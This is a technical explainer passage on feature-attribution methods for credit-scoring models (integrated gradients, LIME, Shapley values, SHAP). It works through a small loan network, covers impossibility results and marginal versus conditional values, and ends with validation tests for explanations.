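Averaging gradients along any smooth route from reference to applicant satisfies all of these requirements. The straight line is the only single route that also always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack invariance, so their scores may reflect accidents of training that don't affect any prediction.

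But invariance gives less protection on loan data than on photographs. If the bank's network had the hidden unit 10·ReLU(D + 2L − 2) in place of 10·ReLU(D + L − 1), it would give all eight kinds of applicant the same scores as before. But on the way from the reference to the refused applicant, the new unit switches on only after two thirds of the distance, and it then responds twice as strongly to L as to D. Integrated gradients would now give about 7.3 for D, 12.7 for L and 2 for H. The axiom still holds, because the two networks give different outputs for inputs such as half a late payment. No applicant can have half a late payment, so the attribution depends on how the network would score applicants who can't exist. For an input like income, the intermediate values are at least possible.

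The method also needs useful gradients. A boosted-tree model's output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A lender with such a model has to use another method.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016. As Schwartz and colleagues describe it, the method fits a simple model around the case in question. The user makes many altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. A computer then fits a small model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, that minimises

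sum over copies of: closeness × (network's output − simple model's output)² + penalty for complexity

The fitted weights are the attribution. A common measure of closeness is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original input and σ is a width the user sets.

For the refused applicant, the possible copies are the eight rows of the bank's table. If the width is set so that each altered input divides a copy's weight by four, and the penalty is left out, the best-fitting sum is −2.4 + 12D + 14L + 2H. It gives the refused applicant 25.6, close to the network's 26. If all eight copies count equally, the best fit is the sum from the discussion of additive models, 1.5 + 9D + 11L + 2H, which gives 23.5. If the width is very narrow, copies with more than one altered input have almost no effect, and the coefficients of D, L and H approach 14, 16 and 2, the same as the gradients.

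The score for high debts can therefore lie anywhere between 9 and 14, depending on the width, which neither the network nor the applicant's file determines. With a narrow width, LIME describes the network accurately near the applicant and poorly elsewhere, while a wide one spreads the error more evenly. With more inputs, the software must draw the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same application can produce different scores unless the software draws many of them. LIME scores also need not add up to the difference between the network's output for the applicant and its output for anyone else.

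### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work in the 1950s on how players who cooperate should divide their winnings. In an attribution, the inputs are the players and the model's output is what they win. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. With n inputs in all, the Shapley value of input i is

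φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The fractions look forbidding, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an equivalent recipe. Put the inputs in a random order, switch them one at a time from the reference's value to the applicant's, and record how much each one changes the output. The Shapley value is the average over all orders.

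Three inputs can be added in six orders. High debts add 4 points in the three orders where they come before the late payment. In the other three, they activate the hidden unit and add 14, so their average is 9. The late payment adds 6 or 16, which averages 11, and the short history always adds 2. The sum is again 22.

| Method, with the no-adverse-factor reference | High debts | Late payment | Short history | Sum |
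|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the applicant | 14 | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Gradient at the reference | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Removing one factor at a time | 14 | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| LIME, with the width used above | 12 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| Shapley values | 9 | 11 | 2 | 22 |

Shapley proved that this is the only division of winnings that satisfies four axioms: completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. The proof explains much of the method's popularity. Symmetry requires that players who contribute equally to every group get equal amounts. The hidden unit needs both high debts and a late payment, so each gets 5 of its 10 points. This even split is a convention for sharing joint credit, and nobody could find it by inspecting the network.

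Integrated gradients and Shapley values follow different conventions, though they agree in the example. Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where they differ, which fits a lender that looks only at the lower of two co-borrowers' incomes. If the incomes are 1 and 3 and the reference is zero for both, integrated gradients credits the lower income with the whole result, because raising the higher one makes no difference at any point on the straight line from the reference to the actual incomes. Shapley values give each income half, because the result rises only when the second income is added, and each income is second in half of the possible orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

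The user also has to choose which output to divide among the inputs. If the output is the decision itself, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan, the Shapley values are ½ for high debts, ½ for the late payment and 0 for the short history, which affects the score but not the refusal. Software for boosted trees often works in log-odds instead of percentages. On that scale, the short history's share of the total rises from 9% to 12%.

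### Making the calculation affordable

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs, and each added input doubles the number of combinations. Geng and colleagues' loan data has 24 inputs, which gives about 16.8 million combinations per applicant. The 87 inputs that Schwartz and colleagues started with would give more than 10²⁶.

The simplest remedy is to average over a random sample of the orders. In the example, high debts add either 4 or 14 points in any one order, so an average over 100 random orders would typically miss the true value by about half a point. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. Each order requires about as many runs of the model as there are inputs, which is practical for a loan application but not for a photograph, since even a 100-by-100-pixel image takes about 10,000 runs per order.

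SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a family of methods and software that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, works like LIME but leaves the user no width to set. When s of the n inputs keep the applicant's values, the combination gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs from n. The fitted sum must also match the model exactly at the applicant and at the reference. With these weights, the fit to all combinations gives the exact Shapley values, so the approximation comes only from using a sample of them. For three inputs the formula gives the six mixed combinations equal weight, and the fit returns 9, 11 and 2.

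Tree SHAP is much faster but works only on models made of decision trees. An applicant's path through a tree of depth six depends on at most six inputs, so the algorithm can work through the branches and count the combinations that would lead down each one. Its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth instead of doubling with every input. The algorithm then adds up the results for all the trees, which the linearity axiom permits. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes models that combine many others as the natural use of that axiom.

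Inputs with several categories need an extra step. Geng and colleagues' model stores home ownership as four yes-or-no columns: mortgage, own, rent and other. They compute a Shapley value for each column and add the four together, so that a loan officer sees a single number for home ownership. Adding the values is sensible for presentation, but a method that switches the columns one at a time may still run the model on impossible data, such as a person who both owns and rents the same home.

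### Comparing the applicant with somebody else

So far the reference has been an applicant with no adverse factors. Suppose the bank instead compares the refused applicant with an approved one whose only adverse factor was a late payment. The approved applicant scores 10, which leaves 16 points to explain. The Shapley values are now 14 for high debts, 0 for the late payment and 2 for the short history. The leading factor has changed from the late payment to high debts, although neither the model nor the refused applicant has changed.

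This is because an attribution divides the gap between two cases. Both applicants have a late payment, so it can't account for any difference between them, but it still affects the other scores. With a late payment already present, high debts turn on the hidden unit in every order, so they get all 10 joint points instead of 5. Integrated gradients gives the same three numbers because the unit is now on along the entire line and the difference in L is zero.

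| Reference | Its score | Points to explain | High debts | Late payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adverse factor | 4 | 22 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Late payment only | 10 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| High debts only | 8 | 18 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| All approved applicants, averaged | 8.3 | 17.7 | 7.7 | 9 | 1 |
| All applicants, averaged | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.75 | 6.75 | 1 |

All five rows are faithful to the network, so a lender could choose the third row to avoid mentioning high debts, or the second to avoid mentioning late payments, without saying anything false about its model. An applicant who receives only the scores could not detect this choice.

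The last two rows use a population as the reference and assume that the kinds of applicant are equally common within each group. This requires comparing the applicant with each member separately and averaging the results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this procedure is correct for Shapley values in which absent inputs come from the population. A single comparison with the average person is quicker but safe only for linear models. Averaging all eight kinds of applicant produces somebody with half of each adverse factor, for whom the network gives 10, whereas the average of its outputs for the eight kinds is 12.5. The attribution would then total 16 points instead of 13.5.

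Another common shortcut is to set every reference value to zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that zero can be an arbitrary code and that the results can be counterintuitive. In a loan file, zero months since the last late payment would describe someone who has just missed a payment, so zero is not a neutral reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference at which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Lending has no equally obvious neutral input. An applicant with a spotless record is a natural reference for explaining a high score, while a refusal is more naturally explained by comparison with an applicant who was only just approved. In the United States the choice of reference also has legal consequences, because the lender must name the principal reasons for a refusal.

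### Inputs that go together

A population reference raises a further problem when inputs are correlated. To compute v(S), the software has to fill in the inputs outside S with something. Marginal Shapley values fill them in from random members of the population, whatever the applicant's other values are. Conditional Shapley values use only people who match the applicant on the inputs in S:

marginal: v(S) = average of f(applicant's values for S, a random person's values for the rest)

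conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) among people X who have the applicant's values for S

Marginal and conditional values agree if the inputs are independent, which is rare in loan files. Suppose the example bank also records whether an applicant is under 25. The network ignores this input, but in the bank's records the applicants under 25 are exactly the ones with short histories. Measured against all applicants, the marginal values are 1 for the short history and 0 for age. The conditional values are ½ each, because knowing either fact reveals the other. If the bank reported the conditional values, it would be saying that age contributed to the score even though the network never used it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows the same effect in a linear model, where an input with a weight of zero gets as much credit as the correlated input the model uses.

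Marginal values avoid this, but they require running the network on people who do not occur in the data, such as a 24-year-old with a long credit history. Training did not constrain the network's output for such people, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that these combinations could distort the scores. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The marginal version still seems better for a lender that wants to know what its network computed, since it always gives a score of zero to an input that does not affect the network's output. The conditional version is more informative about which facts in a file go along with a high score.

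Conditional values are also harder to calculate, because nobody knows the exact distribution of one set of inputs given another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates these values with pretrained networks of the same general kind as TabPFN-3.

The terminology makes it easy to confuse the two versions. SHAP's original definition was conditional, but Kernel SHAP usually treats the inputs as independent, which gives marginal values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use "interventional" to mean marginal. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reserves that word for a different procedure, which fills in the missing inputs using a causal model. A validator who reads "we used SHAP" in a bank's documentation therefore still has to ask which reference and output scale the bank used and how it treated correlated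 inputs. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### What financial firms use

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, gives the most detailed figures on firms' explanation methods. Of the 118 firms that replied, 75% already used AI. Of those, 81% had at least one method of explaining their models, and more than half had three or more. The most common methods were feature importance, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. Boosted trees made up 32% of all reported uses, far more than any other type of model, so firms could use Tree SHAP in many cases.

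Feature importance is a global ranking of the inputs, so it can't explain an individual refusal. Schwartz and colleagues describe the versions that come with XGBoost, which measure how much an input improves the fit when a tree splits on it, how many training cases those splits affect, or how often the trees use it. None of these measures shows whether a higher value of the input raises or lowers the risk. Averaging the size of each input's SHAP scores over many applicants also gives a global ranking. Schwartz and colleagues used such a ranking to choose the inputs for their simpler models.

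These survey figures cover everything from fraud detection to internal paperwork, and only 11% of the reported uses were in retail banking. There is less evidence on lending specifically. Schwartz and colleagues find that research on credit scoring has mostly studied LIME and SHAP, and Geng and colleagues write that financial institutions commonly adopt both. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors also names LIME and SHAP as tools that an insurer might have to use alongside a complex model, with their limitations in mind.

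The next survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published on 26 October 2026, put AI adoption at 86% (Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026).

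## What input scores cannot establish

Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the gap between the model's output for an applicant and its output for the reference among the inputs. People who read an attribution usually want to know something else, such as whether the chance of default would fall if the applicant paid off some debt, or whether the model uses age at all. Several research groups have proved that, for flexible models, attributions alone cannot answer such questions. Their proofs rest on assumptions that fit some credit models better than others.

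### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Suppose a bank's model predicts the chance of default from only the ratio of debts to income. The applicant's ratio is 40% and the reference's is 10%. In a "steady" version of the model, the chance of default rises evenly from 5% at the reference's ratio to 15% at the applicant's. In a "humped" version, it rises from 5% at the reference's ratio to 20% at a ratio of 30%, then falls to 15% at the applicant's. A complete method must attribute the whole gap between the two predictions to the only input, so the ratio gets 10 points in both versions. But paying off a little debt would lower the applicant's predicted risk in the steady version and raise it in the humped one.

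Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen very generally. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. By "linear" they mean only that if a model is a sum of separate curves, each input's attribution depends on its own curve. They make two assumptions:

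- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The bank's model could be any member of a rich family. Near the applicant, the family allows each of the behaviours the user wants to tell apart, and elsewhere it allows the model to continue in straight-line pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

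Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model in the family has both. One can build such a model by fixing its behaviour near the applicant and changing it far away, where the reference cases are, until the attribution equals the chosen value.

Now suppose the user follows some rule, such as "a positive attribution means that raising the input raises the output". Let the rule's sensitivity be its success rate on the hardest model of one kind (say, rising), and its specificity the success rate on the hardest model of the other kind (falling). The theorem states that

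specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves ½ on each, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better. This is a worst-case result. The rule may do better on the models that banks train, but nobody can rule out that it is wrong half the time without knowing more about the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also have an average-case result for much simpler models. They take curves of the form axⁿ − x, draw a from a normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. For a range of reference populations, the attribution and the curve's slope have opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time.

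The theorem applies to inputs such as income and debt ratios if the model is flexible enough, but not to the three-input network from the earlier examples, because each of that network's inputs has only two possible values.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, if it exists, is always enough to determine whether a sufficiently small change in an input would noticeably move the output. Complete and linear methods can fail at this narrow task. Completeness, the main attraction of integrated gradients, is part of the problem because it makes the scores depend on the model's behaviour at the reference, which may be far from the input and irrelevant to the question.

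A more reliable approach is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose a model's output can never change faster than its inputs, with everything on a common scale. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a 5% change in ten inputs together could move the output by more than 1%. The check would have over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. By the same formula, checking a single input takes only five runs. A lender can easily run these tests, but an applicant who receives only the attribution cannot.

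### What an attribution rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding test of whether the user can learn anything from an explanation about the model's other outputs that they could not learn from the applicant's output alone.

The user starts with a family of possible models, such as all decision trees. The model's output for an applicant rules out every model in the family that would have given a different output, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, for some other applicants drawn at random, there is a positive probability that it rules out a combination of outputs that was still possible before the explanation was given. Ruling out even one useless combination is enough, so Günther and colleagues call this condition necessary for a good explanation but by no means sufficient.

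| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its steepness | a function with limits on its steepness and on how fast the steepness changes |
| SHAP (marginal) | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one input each | a decision tree with a known maximum depth |

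The gradient results are easiest to see with a straight line. A person can reconstruct the whole line from one output and the gradient. But if the line may have tiny wiggles, too small to affect any decision, the gradient at one point may reflect only a wiggle.

For SHAP, the proof relies on the attribution depending only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can give a separate tiny region to each applicant who shares no such value, and assign any output there without changing the attribution. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the same construction works for any finite number of them.

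The negative result for sums of one-input trees is the most surprising, since SHAP describes such models perfectly. It returns the height of each input's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height. But the user can't infer anything about the rest of the curve from that one height, because the curve may jump anywhere. Plotting the whole curve, as with the additive models described earlier, avoids this problem.

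These theorems don't transfer directly to lending. The negative results for trees assume that inputs vary continuously, so that two random applicants never share an exact value. Applicants in real loan files often share values, because many columns are yes-or-no answers or rounded figures. The positive results may also be less useful in practice than they seem. A boosted model of 500 trees, each six questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree up to 3,000 questions deep. Because that depth has a known limit, SHAP counts as informative. However, the proof uses more applicants than the tree has leaves, and a tree that deep could have far more leaves than any bank has customers.

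The restriction on the model helps only people who know about it. An applicant who receives a list of attributions but no assurance about how smoothly the model behaves cannot safely infer how it would treat a slightly different application.

### Inputs that move together

A separate dispute is whether a Shapley calculation should break the correlations between inputs (which gives marginal values) or keep them (which gives conditional values). In the earlier example, the applicants under 25 were exactly those with short credit histories, so conditional values attributed half the effect to age even though the network did not use age.

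Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a decisive objection to conditional values. They argue that an attribution is about a computer program, whose inputs cause its output. A user can enter any combination of inputs, however age and credit history are related in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, the user should therefore set it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as the marginal calculation does.

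However, the marginal calculation depends on the program's output for combinations of inputs that no real applicant has. Suppose the bank retrains its network and the new version has an extra unit, 8·ReLU(U − H), where U is 1 for applicants under 25 and H is 1 for short histories. The unit is nonzero only for a person under 25 with a long history. The bank has no such applicants, so the retrained network gives each real applicant the same chance of default as the original did. If half of all applicants have short histories, the attributions for a young applicant are as follows.

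| Shapley values, compared with all applicants | Short history | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, original network | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal, retrained network | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional, either network | ½ | ½ |

According to the marginal values for the retrained network, a short history lowers this applicant's risk and youth raises it. This accurately describes the formula, but it has no bearing on how the bank treats any customer. Conditional values avoid this problem because they are the same for both networks.

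Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They point out that impossible cases are unavoidable when one column is calculated from others. If a file contains income, debts and the ratio between them, the marginal calculation will run the model on ratios that contradict the other two figures.

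They also show that conditional values change when somebody adds a redundant column. In the example bank, measured against all applicants, the refused applicant's late payment gets 6.75 points and high debts get 5.75. If the bank records the late payment in two identical columns, each column gets 3.17 and high debts rise to 6.17. High debts are now the leading factor, although nothing about the applicant or the bank's decisions has changed. The two columns' values add up to 6.33, which puts the late payment narrowly back in front.

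Specialists still disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal values. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because marginal ones can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of Tree SHAP use marginal values by default, so many users get those.

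The retrained network shows that a lender using marginal values should take precautions, such as removing duplicate columns before training and checking how the model behaves on the unrealistic input combinations that the calculation uses.

Removing duplicates also reduces another source of instability. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce equally accurate models that rely on different inputs. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no global ranking of such inputs can match how much each model relies on them, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If two models rely on the inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that matches each model has to change between them. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable ranking, but interchangeable inputs then tie.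 This instability matters less to a bank that trains one model and explains only that one.

Even an attribution that is faithful to the model can mislead people about borrowers. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports proofs that LIME, integrated gradients and both kinds of Shapley value assign importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose bank balances are higher just after payday. The day of the month does not predict default on its own, but a model can use it to correct the balance, so the day gets an attribution. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that people who apply late in the month are riskier.

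### Shapley values as measures of importance

Some objections apply even when inputs are independent. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values suit models that add up their inputs and can be unhelpful for others. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets ½. Adding 1 to the smaller input would raise the output by 10, but adding 1 to the larger would raise it by only 0.1. The equal split is defensible, since halving either input halves the output, but it does not show which input would change the output more if raised by the same amount.

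They also draw on research showing that people explain events by contrast, asking why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values measured against a population explain why the applicant's output differs from the average output. In the example bank, the average is 12.5%, and none of the eight kinds of applicant has that output. A refused applicant is more likely to ask why the bank said no instead of yes.

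In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found models with yes-or-no inputs in which irrelevant inputs get large Shapley values and relevant ones get zero. They count an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. For the example bank's refusal, the only such set is high debts and a late payment, so the short history is irrelevant.

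Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a two-input example. A lending model with the same structure might work like this:

| Applied through | Steady income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | 10% | 10% |
| Bank directly | 4% | 12% |

For an applicant with an irregular income who came through a broker, the model's output is 10%. The broker alone guarantees this output, because income makes no difference for applicants who use one. But measured against the average output of 9% across all four kinds of applicant, the broker's Shapley value is 0 and the irregular income's is 1. The broker's value is 0 because adding it before the income raises the expected output from 9% to 10%, adding it after the income lowers the expected output from 11% to 10%, and the two effects cancel.

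Létoffé and colleagues extend the objection to models whose output changes smoothly, so it does not depend on the abrupt jumps in a decision tree's output. However, they define a misleading attribution as one that disagrees with logical relevance, so a defender of Shapley values can reply that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing that a measure of importance should not give its highest value to an input that plays no part in guaranteeing or changing the prediction.

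Their proposed replacement keeps Shapley's formula but gives a set of inputs a value of 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the broker example, the broker then scores 1 and the income 0, which is clearly better for someone who wants to know what could change the result. The method works less well for numerical outputs. It takes all three adverse factors to guarantee the refused applicant's exact figure of 26%, so each would get a third, even though the short history adds only 2 points. If the user treats differences of up to 2 points as negligible, the short history gets 0 and the other two factors get ½ each. The choice of tolerance therefore matters as much here as the choice of reference does for ordinary Shapley values.

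### How far the defence goes

Defenders of attributions can say that most of these results concern questions the methods were never meant to answer. A Shapley value of 0 for the broker is correct as an average over orders, and 10 points for debts is the correct gap between the applicant and the reference in both the steady and the humped models. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values in this way, by restricting the attribution to a question about a program's inputs.

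The defence is logically sound, but it means that attributions tell users less than many expect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that practitioners typically discard inputs whose average attributions are small. A bank could truthfully say that the late payment accounts for 11 of the 22 points separating the refused applicant from an applicant with no adverse factors. But it would be wrong to say that the refused applicant would have scored 11 points lower without the late payment, because the score would have been 16 points lower.

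The other defence is that credit models may be too simple for the worst cases to arise. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple. But in their experiments on such data, simplicity seemed to help gradients and LIME more than SHAP and integrated gradients, which mostly did about as well as guessing.

A lender can also simplify its model by requiring that the predicted chance of default never fall as debts rise. This rules out the humped model, so the applicant can be sure that paying off debt will not raise the predicted risk. But that assurance comes from the constraint, not the attribution, and neither shows how large the effect of a change would be. If the risk jumps with the first late payment and then levels off, someone with four late payments may get a large attribution for them, yet would have had the same predicted risk with three.

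Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. If they are right, anyone who appeals to simplicity concedes part of Rudin's argument, since people might have been able to read a sufficiently simple model directly. Some models are probably too large to read but smooth and regular enough for attributions to be a fair guide. A lender should test whether its own model is one of these by running it on altered applications, rather than assume that it is.

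## Testing an explanation before relying on it

A bank's validators have access to its network, so they can test an explanation of it before relying on it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the limits of current explanation techniques, and validators can check for these faults. The easiest tests detect only explanations that do not depend on the model, and even the most demanding tests cannot show that an explanation is the right one.

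### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a network should at least depend on the network. Suppose a vendor's tool explains every refusal by listing the adverse factors in the applicant's file, always with late payments first and high debts second. The tool looks sound for the refused applicant in the earlier example, because its order matches that of the Shapley values. A validator can reveal the flaw by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and running the tool again. The list stays the same even though the network now computes something quite different.

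In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. They randomised the weights of a network that recognises objects in photographs, working in 17 stages from the output back to the input. After each stage, they compared the new map of important pixels with the original. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

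Maps from plain gradients changed when the weights did, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

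Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of scrambling the network's weights. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the signs of the scores were ignored, but fell to zero almost immediately if they were included. The outline remained because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input, which puts the image's shape in the map whatever the gradient is. For the same reason, an input in loan data scores zero under any weights if the applicant's value equals the reference value, so a validator should compare the signs and order of the other scores.

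Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed too when the tasks were designed so that the correct answer depended on one particular object in the picture. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image network.

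Passing this test shows only that the explanation changes when the model's weights change. Explanations from a faulty tool that reversed the sign of every Shapley value would change just as much, but they would show the refused applicant's late payment as having helped the application.

### Changing the inputs that are said to matter

A more demanding test is to reset the highest-scoring inputs to their reference values and run the model again. The explanation fails if the output moves no more than it does when randomly chosen inputs are reset. This test can catch an attribution that is calculated correctly but would still mislead its reader. In the earlier example of a lender that treats brokers' clients alike, an applicant with an irregular income who used a broker got a Shapley value of 1 for the income and 0 for the broker. But a steady income would leave that applicant's estimate at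 10%, while applying directly would raise it to 12%.

Resetting inputs can create applicants who could not exist, and the model's output for them may mean little. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative called "remove and retrain", which deletes the supposedly important inputs and trains the model again without them. This avoids impossible applicants, but it tests a different model. If a loan file records late payments in two identical columns and the network uses only one, a network retrained without that column will use the other and predict just as well, so an explanation that correctly identified the first column would fail the test.

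Blattner and Spiess (2023) ran the most detailed public test of explanation tools on credit models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a project with the US non-profit FinRegLab. They used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train models ranging from a logistic regression with few inputs to neural networks with hundreds. They then selected 3,000 credit-card applicants to whom a boosted-tree model gave more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. Tools from five companies, and four open-source set-ups, each had to name four inputs that drove each refusal.

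For each refused applicant, Blattner and Spiess looked for a "neighbour", another person with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs account for the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. They also changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four randomly chosen inputs.

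| Model and method (averages) | Neighbours accepted | Change in chance of default | Refused applicants now accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP (largest positive scores) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models, random inputs | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP (largest positive scores) | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
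| Logistic regression, random inputs | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than chance. But the table doesn't compare LIME and SHAP on equal terms, because two of the three LIME set-ups ranked inputs by the absolute size of their scores. That ranking can pick out inputs with large negative scores, which counted in the applicant's favour and so cannot be reasons for refusal. Two SHAP set-ups that ranked inputs this way also did badly, with roughly a fifth of the neighbours accepted. How a lender uses the scores may therefore matter as much as which method it chooses.

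The two tests also disagree about logistic regression, where SHAP does better on the neighbour test and LIME does better on the test that changes the inputs. One reason they can disagree is that people who match on four inputs tend to match on others too. Suppose the example bank's file also shows whether the bank sent a reminder letter, which it does after every late payment, and the network does not use this column. If a tool gave "high debts and a reminder letter" as the reasons for a refusal, it would pass the neighbour test, because everyone who matches on both has a late payment and is refused. Changing the letter column would reveal the mistake, because the score would stay the same.

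Blattner and Spiess also changed the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones, to check whether the named inputs were only standing in for them. On the complex models, the inputs named by the better SHAP set-ups always had more effect than the correlated inputs, while those named by LIME had more effect only 56% of the time.

For the complex models, changing the four inputs named by even the best tool moved only 15% of refused applicants below the cut-off. Blattner and Spiess point out that many refused applicants were far above the cut-off, and that a model with hundreds of inputs gives each one little weight. A tool can therefore name the four most important inputs correctly and still leave out most of what produced the refusal.

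### Running the explanation again

Validators should also repeat an explanation to see whether it stays the same. They can change the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), alter the application slightly, or retrain the model. The meaning of a changed explanation depends on which of these they did.

If two runs differ only in their random seed, any difference between their explanations is noise from the explanation method. Suppose the bank estimates the refused applicant's Shapley values from ten random orders of the inputs. The exact values are 11 for the late payment and 9 for high debts, but about 17% of runs would wrongly rank high debts first. With 100 orders, fewer than 2% would. The bank can easily fix this by using more orders, but it will not notice the problem if it runs the program only once per applicant.

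If a small alteration to an application changes the explanation, the fault may lie in the model rather than the explanation method. The example network counts debts as high if they exceed 40% of income. If the applicant's debts fell from 41% to 39%, the network's estimated chance of default would drop from 26% to 12%, and the late payment's Shapley value from 11 to 6. Both explanations are equally faithful to the model. The validator has found an abrupt jump in the model's output, which the bank may want to remove regardless of its effect on explanations.

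Retraining can change an explanation even if the decisions hardly change. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, fitted a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to medical data on diabetes. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations for a patient could differ markedly even when their predictions matched. Each explanation may describe its own model correctly, but a lender that updates its model every few months could give two similar applicants different reasons.

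*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) proposes ways to measure how much explanations change, using credit data. One is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of an input's score across repeated runs divided by the average score. Another compares ranked lists of inputs from the top down. The study concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a model reliable.

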